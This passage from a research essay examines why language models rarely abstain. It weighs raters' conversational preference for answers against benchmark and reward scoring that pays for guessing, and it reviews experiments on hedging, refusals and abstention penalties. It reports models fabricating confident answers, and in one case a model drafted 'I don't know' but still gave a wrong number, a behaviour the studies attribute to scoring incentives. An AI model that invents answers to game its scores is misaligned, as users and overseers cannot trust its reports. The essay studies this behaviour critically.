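Finally, the penalties should vary with culture and setting as conversation does. Stivers and Robinson's doubt about stratified societies concerns who may answer, not whether an answer is better than none. Since answers came faster than non-answers in ten quite different languages, differences between countries may be modest, but differences between settings should be easier to find. The same rater should tolerate "I don't know" more in a draft witness statement than in reply to a casual question. A taste for confidence might also vary between places, so variation would support the conversational account only if it matched what researchers had separately observed in conversation.

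| Reply | If raters want an answer | If raters like confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1911." | Joint first | Second |
| "I'm certain it opened in 1911." | Joint first, or slightly lower | First |
| "I think it opened in 1911, but I'm not sure." | Below the plain statement, above all non-answers | Well below the plain statement |
| "I don't know. I have no information about that library." | Above a bare "I don't know" | No better than a bare "I don't know" |
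| "Which town?" | Below any answer, unless raters see what follows | Unclear |
| "I can't help with that question." | At or near the bottom | Unclear, since the wording is quite firm |

The refusal is a useful case because it is confident but doesn't answer the question. If raters rank it below the hedged answer, a preference for confident wording can't easily explain their choice. But they might dislike the refusal for other reasons, such as the implication that the user asked for something improper. A pair such as "I think it opened in 1911" and a firmly worded "I have no record of that" would be a better test.

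### Is a rater like someone in a conversation?

A rater usually reads a question that somebody else asked, so they are more like a person overhearing a conversation than someone taking part in it, and overhearers can judge differently. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compared ratings of chatbots designed for empathetic conversation. Outside raters did not reproduce the judgements of the people who had talked to the chatbots, and they agreed poorly with one another. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* likewise found that outside raters and users disagreed about which models summarised text well. A rater who doesn't need to know when the library opened may not mind much if the model doesn't answer.

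The best reply is that bystanders apply the norm too. Cammie hadn't asked whether the fax machine had to be on, and the boy hadn't asked what his father was doing, but both answered when the person addressed didn't, evidently because they thought the questioner should get an answer. A rater who considers which response would better serve the user takes a similar view of someone else's question. But bystanders at a breakfast table know the questioner and will still be sitting there if the question goes unanswered, so the norm may be weaker in raters. We could test this by comparing raters who judge strangers' prompts with raters who write their own, as Anthropic's early raters did. If people dislike non-answers because they need the answer, raters who wrote their own questions should penalise non-answers more.

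A more basic objection is that conversational preference is a pattern in how people time and word their replies, not a wish, so using it to predict what raters will choose might be a mistake. A dispreferred reply is also not an offence. Nobody told Michael off for not knowing about the peas, because he gave a good reason.

A defender of the account can accept all this and still expect raters to favour answers. People often apply standards they don't personally care about. A teacher may mark down a formal letter for lacking a greeting, even if the teacher doesn't care about greetings. If people treat an answer as the normal reply and a non-answer as something to excuse, a rater who has to say which response is better can choose on that basis. Even a slight preference can decide the comparison. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because a rater could see an answer as the normal reply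 to a question and still think "I don't know" was the right reply in this case, as a listener at the dinner table presumably would have with Michael.

People also may not treat a machine as a speaker. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) studied visitors talking to a robot called Pepper in a museum and people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home while they played cards or read the newspaper. In both settings, people adjusted how they talked because the machine might respond to anything it heard, including remarks meant for someone else. The paper also reviews earlier studies in which users learned to speak only during the brief periods when a device was listening. If people form new habits for talking to machines, we can't assume that they also apply their habits from human conversation.

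But these new habits mostly concern when to speak, which a rater reading text doesn't have to manage. The Amazon Echo recordings suggest that people accept longer delays from a device but still expect an answer. Rob waited 3.3 seconds for his radio station without any sign of trouble, a silence that would have been very awkward between two people. Yet when the device didn't do what the families asked, they rephrased their requests. After one request got 4.5 seconds of silence, Susan said "uh", and Emma said that "she didn't like that". Fischer and colleagues treat this as Emma's assessment of why the device hadn't responded. She may have been joking, but she gave the sort of explanation that a person would normally give for not answering.

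The families may have persisted simply because they expected a product to work. People also try again when a search engine finds nothing, without thinking it has ignored them. Raters might likewise mark down "I don't know" as they would an encyclopaedia with a missing entry. In that case, an excuse should make little difference unless it helps the user find the answer elsewhere. If a reason with no practical use, such as "I have no information about that library", reliably reduced the penalty, that would be better evidence that raters were judging the response as a turn in a conversation.

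## Two rival explanations: scoring rules and justified penalties

Raters' conversational habits are only one possible reason why chatbots seldom admit ignorance. Another is that the scoring systems developers use to train and compare models usually give no credit for admitting it, so a model scores better by guessing, whether a person or a computer does the scoring. Raters may also mark non-answers down because non-answers deserve lower scores. Someone who wants to know when the library opened gets less from "I don't know" than from a date that is probably right.

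### Why guessing pays when abstention earns nothing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student sitting an exam. Most exams give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who doesn't know should guess. The paper proposes a scoring rule that can make guessing a mistake. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 given in the instructions.

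Suppose a model's answer has a chance p of being right. On average, giving it earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when this average is above 0. Multiplying the average by the positive number 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if p is greater than t.

With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. With a 70% chance, it loses 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain.

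When t is 0, there is no penalty and the rule is ordinary right-or-wrong marking. A model with a one-in-fifty chance of naming the right year gains 0.02 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under this kind of marking, whatever information the model has. Their proof is that at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero.

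They also checked ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each response from 1 to 10, and its rubric may score "I don't know" lower than a fair response that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding special tests for invented answers will help much while the main tests still reward guessing. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

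Some training uses the same scoring rule directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) points out that the automatic checks developers use to train models on mathematics typically give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. No rater is involved, so conversational habits cannot explain what the model learns there.

### The same arithmetic with human raters

Raters can also teach a model to guess even if they don't dislike non-answers. If raters have an answer key and rank "I don't know" below a right answer but above a wrong one, an answer with a chance p of being right beats "I don't know" in a share p of comparisons. If training favours whichever reply wins more often, the model should answer when p is above 0.5, as it would under Kalai and colleagues' rule with a 1-point penalty.

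Without an answer key, raters may recognise only a share d of the wrong answers. An answer then loses to "I don't know" only when it is wrong and they notice, which happens in a share (1 − p) × d of comparisons. If they notice 80% of errors, the answer wins more than half the time whenever p is above 0.375. If they notice half or fewer, it wins more than half the time at any p above zero, so the model learns to answer every question.

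Real reward models are less tidy than this, but the arithmetic shows that the outcome need not depend much on conversational norms. These hypothetical raters would choose "I don't know" over every error they spotted. A conversational preference for answers would lower the threshold further, but when raters catch few errors, the threshold is already close to zero.

Scoring rules explain why models don't abstain better than they explain why models don't hedge. A grader looking for "1911" will normally accept "I think it opened in 1911", so the hedge doesn't change the score. Right-or-wrong marking does discourage deliberately vague answers, though. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a student who bluffs on a question about a date by writing "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest.

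### Errors that arise before preference training

Some invented answers originate in pretraining. A base model learns to match the statements in its training text, and Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their main example is birthdays. The model learns very well what a birthday looks like, but no pattern connects a person's name to a date, so it can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned.

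Their proof turns a question about generating statements into one about judging them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any base model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above a cutoff, set at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The proof then links the two tasks:

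error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ.

For birthdays, the ratio in the third term is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is usually small in a base model, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its match to the text, and training would already have done that. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate many false ones.

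The proof also implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The same presumably holds for the opening dates of small-town libraries. Other errors come from models that are badly suited to a task or from mistakes in the training text.

Such errors are not inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, although its output would match ordinary text very poorly. Later training could in principle move a model toward this behavior. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

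So rater preferences can't be the original source of fabrication, though they may help explain why it persists. The mixture of successes and failures is also roughly what one would expect if raters often catch errors such as conspiracy theories but rarely catch ones such as the wrong opening year for a library.

### Eleven models and a 100-point penalty

If a model guesses because guessing has always been rewarded, it might stop when told that errors are heavily penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with 11 leading models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. They used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, medical exam questions from MedQA, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They told the models that they could reply "I don't know" and should maximize their expected score. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and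 a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. In a control condition, the instructions didn't mention points.

A penalty of 100 means a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. Yet abstention stayed near zero at every penalty on the mathematics problems, and was exactly zero across more than 70,000 responses to the medical questions. The models got between 6% and 36% of the medical questions wrong. At the highest penalty, even a model with a 6% error rate loses about 5 points per question on average, while one that always abstained would lose nothing.

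The task in one mathematics problem was to find two people's combined later salary, but the size of one person's raise was missing. The penalty for an error was 5 points. DeepSeek-V3's working included mentions of the ambiguity and the penalty, and a draft of "I don't know" as the safest reply. Its final answer, 99076.92, was wrong.

On the science questions, however, which the models found much harder, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from about 5% without a penalty to 21% at the highest one, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from under 2% to 11%. These rates are still far too low for a 100-point penalty, but they show that some models respond to stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a weaker response in a similar test. Models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, even though one of the three benchmarks was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult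 questions from many fields.

Kalai and colleagues ran their own test for a later version of their paper, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. This version gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The threshold is the same, because the new scores are the earlier ones multiplied by 1 − t, plus t. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), four frontier models abstained more often as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

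### Why these tests don't isolate the cause

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training that rewarded any answer over no answer. That may be right, but they also say that preference training can treat abstention as unhelpful, and that the developers of leading reasoning models haven't documented the rewards they used. Models like these have usually had both preference training and training with automatic checks. If raters had taught them to avoid "I don't know", the results could look much the same.

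Mohamadi and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with small models, starting from the same model and changing only the scoring. Models trained with no penalty for errors almost never abstained, while those trained with a penalty learned to. A scoring rule can therefore produce the behaviour without a rater. The experiment doesn't show how much of the behaviour in a commercial chatbot came from such rules and how much from people's choices.

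A model might also ignore a stated penalty because it can't apply the rule. Moon tested four families of small open models at three stages of training, using Kalai and colleagues' newer wording on trivia questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention depended on whether the prompt offered a specific reply, and hardly at all on the size of the penalty.

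Moon then ran a test in which the models didn't have to judge their own chances of being correct. The prompt gave a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, and the models chose whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, for example, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

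Larger models may well do better at this, and not all of their mistakes come from guessing too often. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%, which a tendency to guess can't explain. Penalty tests measure a mixture of how willing a model is to abstain, how well it estimates its chance of being right, and whether it can follow an unfamiliar rule.

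Moon's comparison of training stages bears more directly on preference training. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence was about 9 percentage points higher after the preference stage than after the imitation stage. This suggests that something in the preference stage contributes to overconfidence, at least in these models, which share much of their training data. But the comparison is observational, and it doesn't show what the people or models judging the responses disliked.

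Evidence about clarifying questions is similarly ambiguous. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in full and again with a crucial detail missing. For instance, a question that named Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer only about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Sadi and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring would predict this pattern. A conversational preference for answers would predict it too, though the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged questions.

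The rubric for that experiment counted a reply that only asked for clarification as an abstention, but the two human raters marked many such replies as incorrect, including all 19 that both had scored. Sadi and colleagues later relabelled 247 clarification requests and refusals. Perhaps the raters felt that a question deserved an answer. They were also comparing replies with an answer key, which makes it easy to mark anything that doesn't match as wrong.

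### When a non-answer deserves a lower rating

The threshold rule can also be used to defend raters who choose the answer. The right value of t depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong drug dose, for example, might do far more harm than a wrong opening year in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm varies too much between problems, applications and users. If a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right 80% of the time, a rater who prefers them to "I don't know" is making the better choice for any user whose threshold is below 0.8. To tell whether a low rating for abstention reflects bias, we therefore also have to know how often the competing answers were right and how much harm the errors would have done.

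Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Bother Me Again?* that repeated questions and needless confirmations can also turn a capable assistant into a burden, especially one that a person uses every day. The same person may want an assistant to act alone on work tasks but check before sending a message to family. A rater judging a stranger's prompt seldom knows which the stranger would want.

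Grice described the underlying conflict in his 1975 essay *Logic and Conversation*. Two of his maxims are to say enough and to say only what one has evidence for, and they clash when a speaker knows only part of what the listener needs. In his example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to be much help, and the listener can infer that the speaker doesn't know the town.

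In Grice's example, the speaker resolves the clash by giving less information and keeping to the evidence. Ordinary conversation therefore doesn't simply favour answers over honesty, and a rater who applied both maxims would not reward an invented date. A model with some relevant evidence could likewise give a less specific answer instead of guessing or saying "I don't know", such as that the library opened before the First World War.

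Raters may not reward that reply as much as it deserves. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one problem, people compared two estimates of US federal spending on education in 1987, $18–20 billion and $20–40 billion. They were told that the true figure was $22.5 billion. Most preferred the narrower estimate, although only the wider one contained the true figure.

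That choice is defensible. The narrow estimate was close, the wide one ruled out little, and for many purposes a near miss is more useful than a very wide range. The defence is weaker for the library example. Someone settling a quiz question gains nothing from a year that is nearly right, and someone who needs only the rough period would do as well with an honest range. Yaniv and Foster's participants also knew the true figure, so they could see that the narrow estimate was close. A rater without an answer key can see that "1911" is more precise than "between 1900 and 1920", but not whether it is close to the true year.

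People's reactions to uncertainty also depend on how the speaker expresses it. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then either rated the advice or chose between advisers. They judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When they chose between advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice.

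This counts against a general dislike of uncertainty. It is also a problem for the view that raters penalise only what is less useful, because "I'm not sure, but probably 1911" and "1911 is the most likely year" tell the user much the same thing. If raters treat them differently, they are responding to something besides the information. But advice about uncertain events is a special case, because nobody expects an adviser to know the result of a match in advance, whereas someone could have looked up the year a library opened.

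### What hedges are worth to users

The defence of raters also holds only if hedges are of little use, but experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that they can be very useful. Their first experiment showed that people seldom look up an answer that comes without a hedge, so a rater who prefers "It opened in 1911" to "I think it opened in 1911" is choosing a reply that the user probably won't check.

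Zhou and colleagues then ran a longer game with feedback. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a question about an obscure capital city and an answer from an AI agent called Marvin. They could rely on the answer, which earned a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, or look it up later for no points. Half the answers were wrong, so always relying on Marvin would score zero, as would always looking the answer up. To do better, participants had to notice how Marvin worded each answer.

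In one version, Marvin used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. Participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the strengthened answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Their own knowledge can't explain this, because the researchers picked capitals that few people know.

A few overconfident answers left participants less able to use Marvin's wording, even after it became reliable. In another version, five of Marvin's first 20 answers were wrong but strongly worded. Participants made the correct decision in 76% of those 20 rounds, and in only 86% of the remaining 30, when the wording was reliable. When the five misleading answers were instead right but hedged, participants did worse at first, at 66%, but then reached 98%.

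These results are probably too favorable. Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying. In the successful version, Marvin hedged only when its answer was wrong, which no real model could manage. Looking something up also carried no penalty, whereas in life it takes time and may not be possible. And since Marvin always gave an answer, the game didn't measure the value of "I don't know".

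Even so, the game gives a reason to doubt that penalties for hedges are generally justified. A hedge is valuable when it helps users tell which answers to check. Participants learned Marvin's habits from feedback over many rounds, but a rater usually sees one pair of responses and never learns whether the model's hedges predict its errors. Current models' hedges track their errors only weakly, so a rater who gives them little credit may be judging them fairly. But penalizing every hedge, informative or not, does not reward a model for making its hedges more informative.

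### Four questions that separate the explanations

The three explanations can all be partly true. Raters are also a source of scores, and they might give "I don't know" so little credit because of a conversational habit. But the explanations make different predictions on four questions.

1. **Do raters mark down hedges, refusals and questions back?** If they apply conversational norms, they should penalise non-answers more than hedged answers, even when a non-answer is the best reply available. If the penalties are justified, they should disappear when the competing answer is wrong or the question can't be answered as it stands. The scoring explanation can do without any dislike of non-answers, since raters who merely miss errors produce the same result.

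2. **Does a small penalty in the ratings become a large one in the model?** If raters have only a slight preference for answers, something in training must magnify it before it could account for models that almost never abstain. Scoring that gives abstention no credit can produce that extreme by itself, because guessing pays at any chance above zero. And if raters' penalties are modest and reasonable but the model's are severe, the fault lies in the training more than in the raters.

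3. **Do the same preferences explain sycophancy and invented answers?** Conversation analysts describe one preference for answers and another for agreement, which could encourage fabrication and sycophancy respectively. Right-or-wrong scoring encourages invented answers but should discourage agreement with a user's mistake, since the resulting answer is wrong. Raters who care only about usefulness should reject both whenever they can detect them, so these faults should be commonest where checking is hardest.

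4. **Can instructions to raters change the outcome?** If the cause is a conversational habit, telling raters to set it aside should help, provided that they can. If the cause is scoring elsewhere, in benchmarks and automatic checks, new instructions to raters will achieve little until that scoring changes too. And if raters are mostly right already, telling them to reward abstention will make models less useful, unless the raters also get the facts they need to tell a warranted "I don't know" from an unnecessary one.

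## Do raters mark down hedges, refusals and questions back?

Researchers can look for a penalty in two ways. They can count what raters chose in existing preference data, where the choices are real but the responses differ in many ways at once, or they can run experiments in which people judge replies written to differ in one respect. Most of the evidence on hedges comes from counting, and most of the evidence on refusals comes from experiments.

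### Hedges in public preference data

Zhou and colleagues measured how often hedges and strengtheners appeared in the chosen and rejected texts of four public datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant.

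In pairwise comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener.

The result for strengtheners fits poorly with the idea that raters simply like confidence, which predicts that they would rank "I'm certain it opened in 1911" first. The conversational account predicted that the plain statement would do as well as the strengthened one or slightly better. The penalty for hedges is consistent with both ideas. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but don't favor certainty. However, plain text beat hedged text and strengthened text by the same margin, so some of the measured bias may be a mild dislike of any remark about certainty. Only the direct comparison of hedges with strengtheners suggests that raters dislike uncertainty in particular.

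All these differences are small. About 5% of rejected texts contained a hedge, compared with about 4.5% of chosen texts. Hedging can't have decided many of the choices, since around 95% of texts had no hedge.

Two of the datasets are also a poor match for the library question. One compares summaries, where a word such as "may" might only repeat a doubt in the original text. The second has "Synthetic" in its title, which suggests that people did not make the choices in it. The remaining two are OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which compare answers to questions, and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations, where some choices were about avoiding harm.

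The bigger problem is that nobody held correctness fixed. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models, 32% of the hedged answers were right, against 53% of those with strengtheners. Suppose a rater with an answer key compares one of each, picks the right one if only one is right, and otherwise tosses a coin. At those accuracies, and if the two answers' errors are unrelated, the strengthened answer would win about 60% of the time, even though the rater ignores wording. This is only an illustration, because the accuracies come from different models and questions, but it shows that a modest difference in accuracy could produce a larger penalty than the one in the datasets.

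### Hedges on the same answer

To separate a dislike of hedges from a dislike of errors, researchers have to vary the wording of the same answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) does this with models' answers to factual questions. GPT-4o wrote versions with strengtheners, such as "I am confident that" before a statement about Watson and Crick's model of DNA, and versions with hedges. People then checked whether each answer was correct and made the wording sound natural. The design suits the question, but the study tested language models as judges, so its results apply to comparisons made by models, not by human raters.

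*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment with 210 people. In a puzzle game, a "Helper" tells a "Worker" which piece to place, and the Worker replies. Participants read the record of a game and judged the Worker's latest move, with different groups seeing differently worded replies. On average, they rated the move's correctness at 77.6 out of 100 after a generic reply and 56.1 after a hedged one. They accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves after generic replies and 36.4% after hedged ones, which was close to the 30.1% accepted by a group that could see the board.

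Some of that drop may have come from the added detail, since replies that described the move without hedging also lowered the rating, to 67.3. Participants who read hedges also became better at telling right moves from wrong ones. The Worker had placed only 36% of the pieces correctly in the puzzles the study drew on, so the 77.6 rating was probably far too high.

This experiment measured belief, but belief could lower ratings in a simple way. A rater who takes "I think it opened in 1921" as a sign that 1921 may be wrong has a good reason to choose "It opened in 1911", even without a conversational norm. That reason disappears if both responses give the same year. The hedge then does the user no harm and may be a useful warning, so a rater who still preferred the plain version would be reacting to the wording alone. Gaertig and Simmons found that people marked advisers down for "not sure",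 but not for ranges or probabilities, which suggests that some raters would do this. However, neither experiment had raters choose between two versions of the same factual answer, which is the comparison needed to answer the question.

### Refusals on safety grounds

Most research on refusals covers requests that a model declines because they could cause harm. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 replies to such requests on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. Each request came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book or looking for jokes to use against a particular group.

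The replies were of five kinds:

- **Direct refusal:** "I can't answer that."
- **Refusal with a reason:** the model declines and explains why.
- **Redirection:** the model declines but offers related, safer information.
- **Partial compliance:** the model gives general, deliberately vague information and never states that it is refusing.
- **Full compliance:** the model does what the user asked.

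Participants liked full compliance best and direct refusals least. Their imagined motive made almost no difference to their preference for full compliance. Refusals with a reason and redirections ranked in between. Partial compliance was the best-liked form of refusal, and it lowered every positive measure by less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

The conversational account predicts the gain from giving a reason, although a reason can also help the user rephrase the request. The account also implies that pointing the user elsewhere should help more than a reason alone, but redirections did slightly worse than refusals with a reason. The test was not quite fair, because these redirections led to a safer topic. Brenda's reply that the fax number was on the machine upstairs told Ana where to get the number she wanted.

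Partial compliance may have done well because it resembles an answer. Zheng and colleagues note that people use similar tactics to be polite when a plain refusal would strain a relationship. But partial compliance also contained some information, so participants who cared only about usefulness would have preferred it too. This preference could be harmful if it extends to questions a model can't answer. The equivalent reply to the library question would be a pleasant paragraph about how towns came to have libraries, with no indication that the model can't supply the year.

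The participants, all in the United States, were playing a part and rated prepared replies one at a time. Votes in Chatbot Arena are closer to real preference data. Users of that website put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports Pasch's finding that these users substantially penalised refusals made on ethical grounds compared with standard responses.

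The penalty for refusing on ethical grounds may not apply to "I don't know". An ethical refusal implies that the model could have answered and that the user shouldn't have asked. Either implication may annoy people, and an admission of ignorance carries neither.

### Admissions of ignorance

Nahar and colleagues' own experiment is much closer to the library question. Each of their 599 participants judged 18 replies from an AI system. Some replies were correct, some were invented, and in most groups of participants, others were refusals ("I'm unable to answer that question"), with or without a reason. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct and invented answers to the same questions, so the two kinds were similar in topic and format.

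Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the non-answers. They preferred the invented answers to the non-answers even though they rated the invented ones less accurate than the correct ones.

Participants may have had good reason to penalize non-answers here, even though the competing answer was wrong, because they had no answer key. They could rate an invented answer as less accurate than another without knowing it was false, and someone who thought it was 60% likely to be right could reasonably prefer it to nothing. The questions also had known answers. They came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the researchers had skipped obscure topics. An assistant that can't answer such questions has fallen short, unlike one that has no record of a small town's library. Participants also rated one reply at a time, so their satisfaction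 is only a guide to what they would choose in a comparison.

When the system gave a reason for not answering, it said either that it had too little relevant information or that its information was conflicting. Giving a reason raised satisfaction when non-answers were rare, but not when they were frequent. "I have too little information" gives the user nothing to act on, so the gain is some evidence for the conversational account. But the gain could also have come from the reports of conflicting information, which are useful warnings, or from the greater length of replies with reasons. Reasons may have stopped helping when non-answers were frequent because a repeated excuse becomes less acceptable, as it does between people, though users may equally have decided that the system was bad.

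Nahar and colleagues measured each participant's "need for cognitive closure", which is how strongly a person wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. If people penalized non-answers mainly because they personally crave certainty, participants who scored high on this measure should have preferred answers more strongly. They didn't when judging individual replies, although they gave the systems that refused a lower overall evaluation. The result for individual replies fits a shared expectation better than an individual taste, but it could also arise because nearly everyone finds an answer more useful than a non-answer.

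Participants also rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. A developer therefore can't assume that raters will score a model's answers higher if it declines other questions.

At first sight, the *Amulet* analysis of conversational principles suggests that raters do not always mark down admissions of ignorance. Ramnath and colleagues had GPT-4o compare chosen and rejected responses on twelve principles, including recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. In all four sets of conversations, the chosen response did better on that principle in a substantial share of pairs.

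However, GPT-4o had to name the better response in the same reply, so its overall opinion may have influenced its labels. A response can also respect the limits of its knowledge without being a non-answer, for example by stating what an answer depends on. One worked example in GPT-4o's instructions shows how an honest non-answer could still lose on a simple count of principles. A user asks which forms they need for a boat mooring. One response admits that it isn't very familiar with the process and offers to look it up, while the other describes a rental contract, insurance paperwork and registration. In the example, the first response wins on recognising its limits, but the second wins on five other principles, including truthfulness.

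### Questions back

Sadi and colleagues found by accident that their raters had marked many clarifying questions as incorrect instead of as abstentions. One such reply expressed uncertainty about which team the user meant and requested more context.

Agreement checks did not reveal that the two raters were making the same mistake. They agreed on the correctness of 92.5% of the 120 factual replies they had both scored, but both had marked all 19 pure clarification requests in that set as incorrect. The researchers then used an AI model to help review 468 replies that contained clarification or refusal language, and changed 247 labels to abstentions.

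Before the audit, the raters' labels counted none of the written clarification requests or refusals as abstentions. The final results contain 251 abstentions, of which four were cases where a model had returned no text and the other 247 were relabeled in the audit. Such a uniform result looks more like a shared working rule than a conversational preference for answers, because raters who merely found these replies irritating would presumably have labeled some of them as abstentions.

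The raters were two of the paper's authors, so the 247 labels aren't independent judgements by ordinary raters. Their paper describes clarification as often the best response to an incomplete question, yet they scored it as failure, most likely because the task was organised around matching an answer key. That fits the scoring explanation at least as well as the conversational one.

Preference data could provide a better test. Shaikh and colleagues found fewer questions in preferred responses, but they counted them in only one synthetic dataset. Ramnath and colleagues labelled what each response did, such as answering or asking, and found that the chosen and rejected responses had different labels in about 77% of pairs from Anthropic's data. Researchers could use such labels to see how often raters chose an answer over a question, and whether they did so less often when the user's request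 was incomplete. Some training methods address the same problem by letting raters see the next exchange.

### Differences between languages

If raters apply conversational habits when they judge answers, their penalties should vary with those habits. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether the same person reacts differently to hedges in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages, with the opening words of a model's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

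French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. In Japanese, people were more willing to rely on answers with any marker of certainty or uncertainty, including hedges. They relied on answers with strengtheners about 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. Linguists had already found that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", so a hedge may be a weaker sign of doubt in Japanese.

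The conversational account depends on this kind of variation. The result also suggests that raters working in Japanese might penalise hedges less, if the penalty comes from reading a hedge as a sign of error. But the experiment measured reliance, not which response people thought better, and all its replies were the beginnings of answers. It therefore can't show whether speakers of any language rank answers above non-answers when they rate a model.

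Nor do these studies compare settings, such as casual questions and witness statements.

### How stable the choices are

All these interpretations assume that a rater's choice reflects a reasonably settled judgement, which Ghafouri and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They looked at pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. In about 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

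In another example, closer to hedging, someone asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the model gave a neutral reply. The same rater scored that reply 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it can look balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind at the time. A hedged answer such as "I think it opened in 1911, but I'm not sure" can similarly be read as honest or unhelpful.

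Raters may be more consistent when they compare two responses than when they give scores, but they still change some of their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated earlier comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Those responses differed in how they used remembered information about the user, which may be harder to judge than a date.

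Random inconsistency in raters' choices can hide part of a real penalty for hedging. Suppose each person has a favourite in every pair but picks it only 80% of the time. If shown the same pair twice, they would make the same choice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If 60% of favourites were plain statements and 40% were hedged answers, the recorded choices would split 56 to 44. The small differences in Zhou and colleagues' data therefore don't prove that raters care little about hedges.

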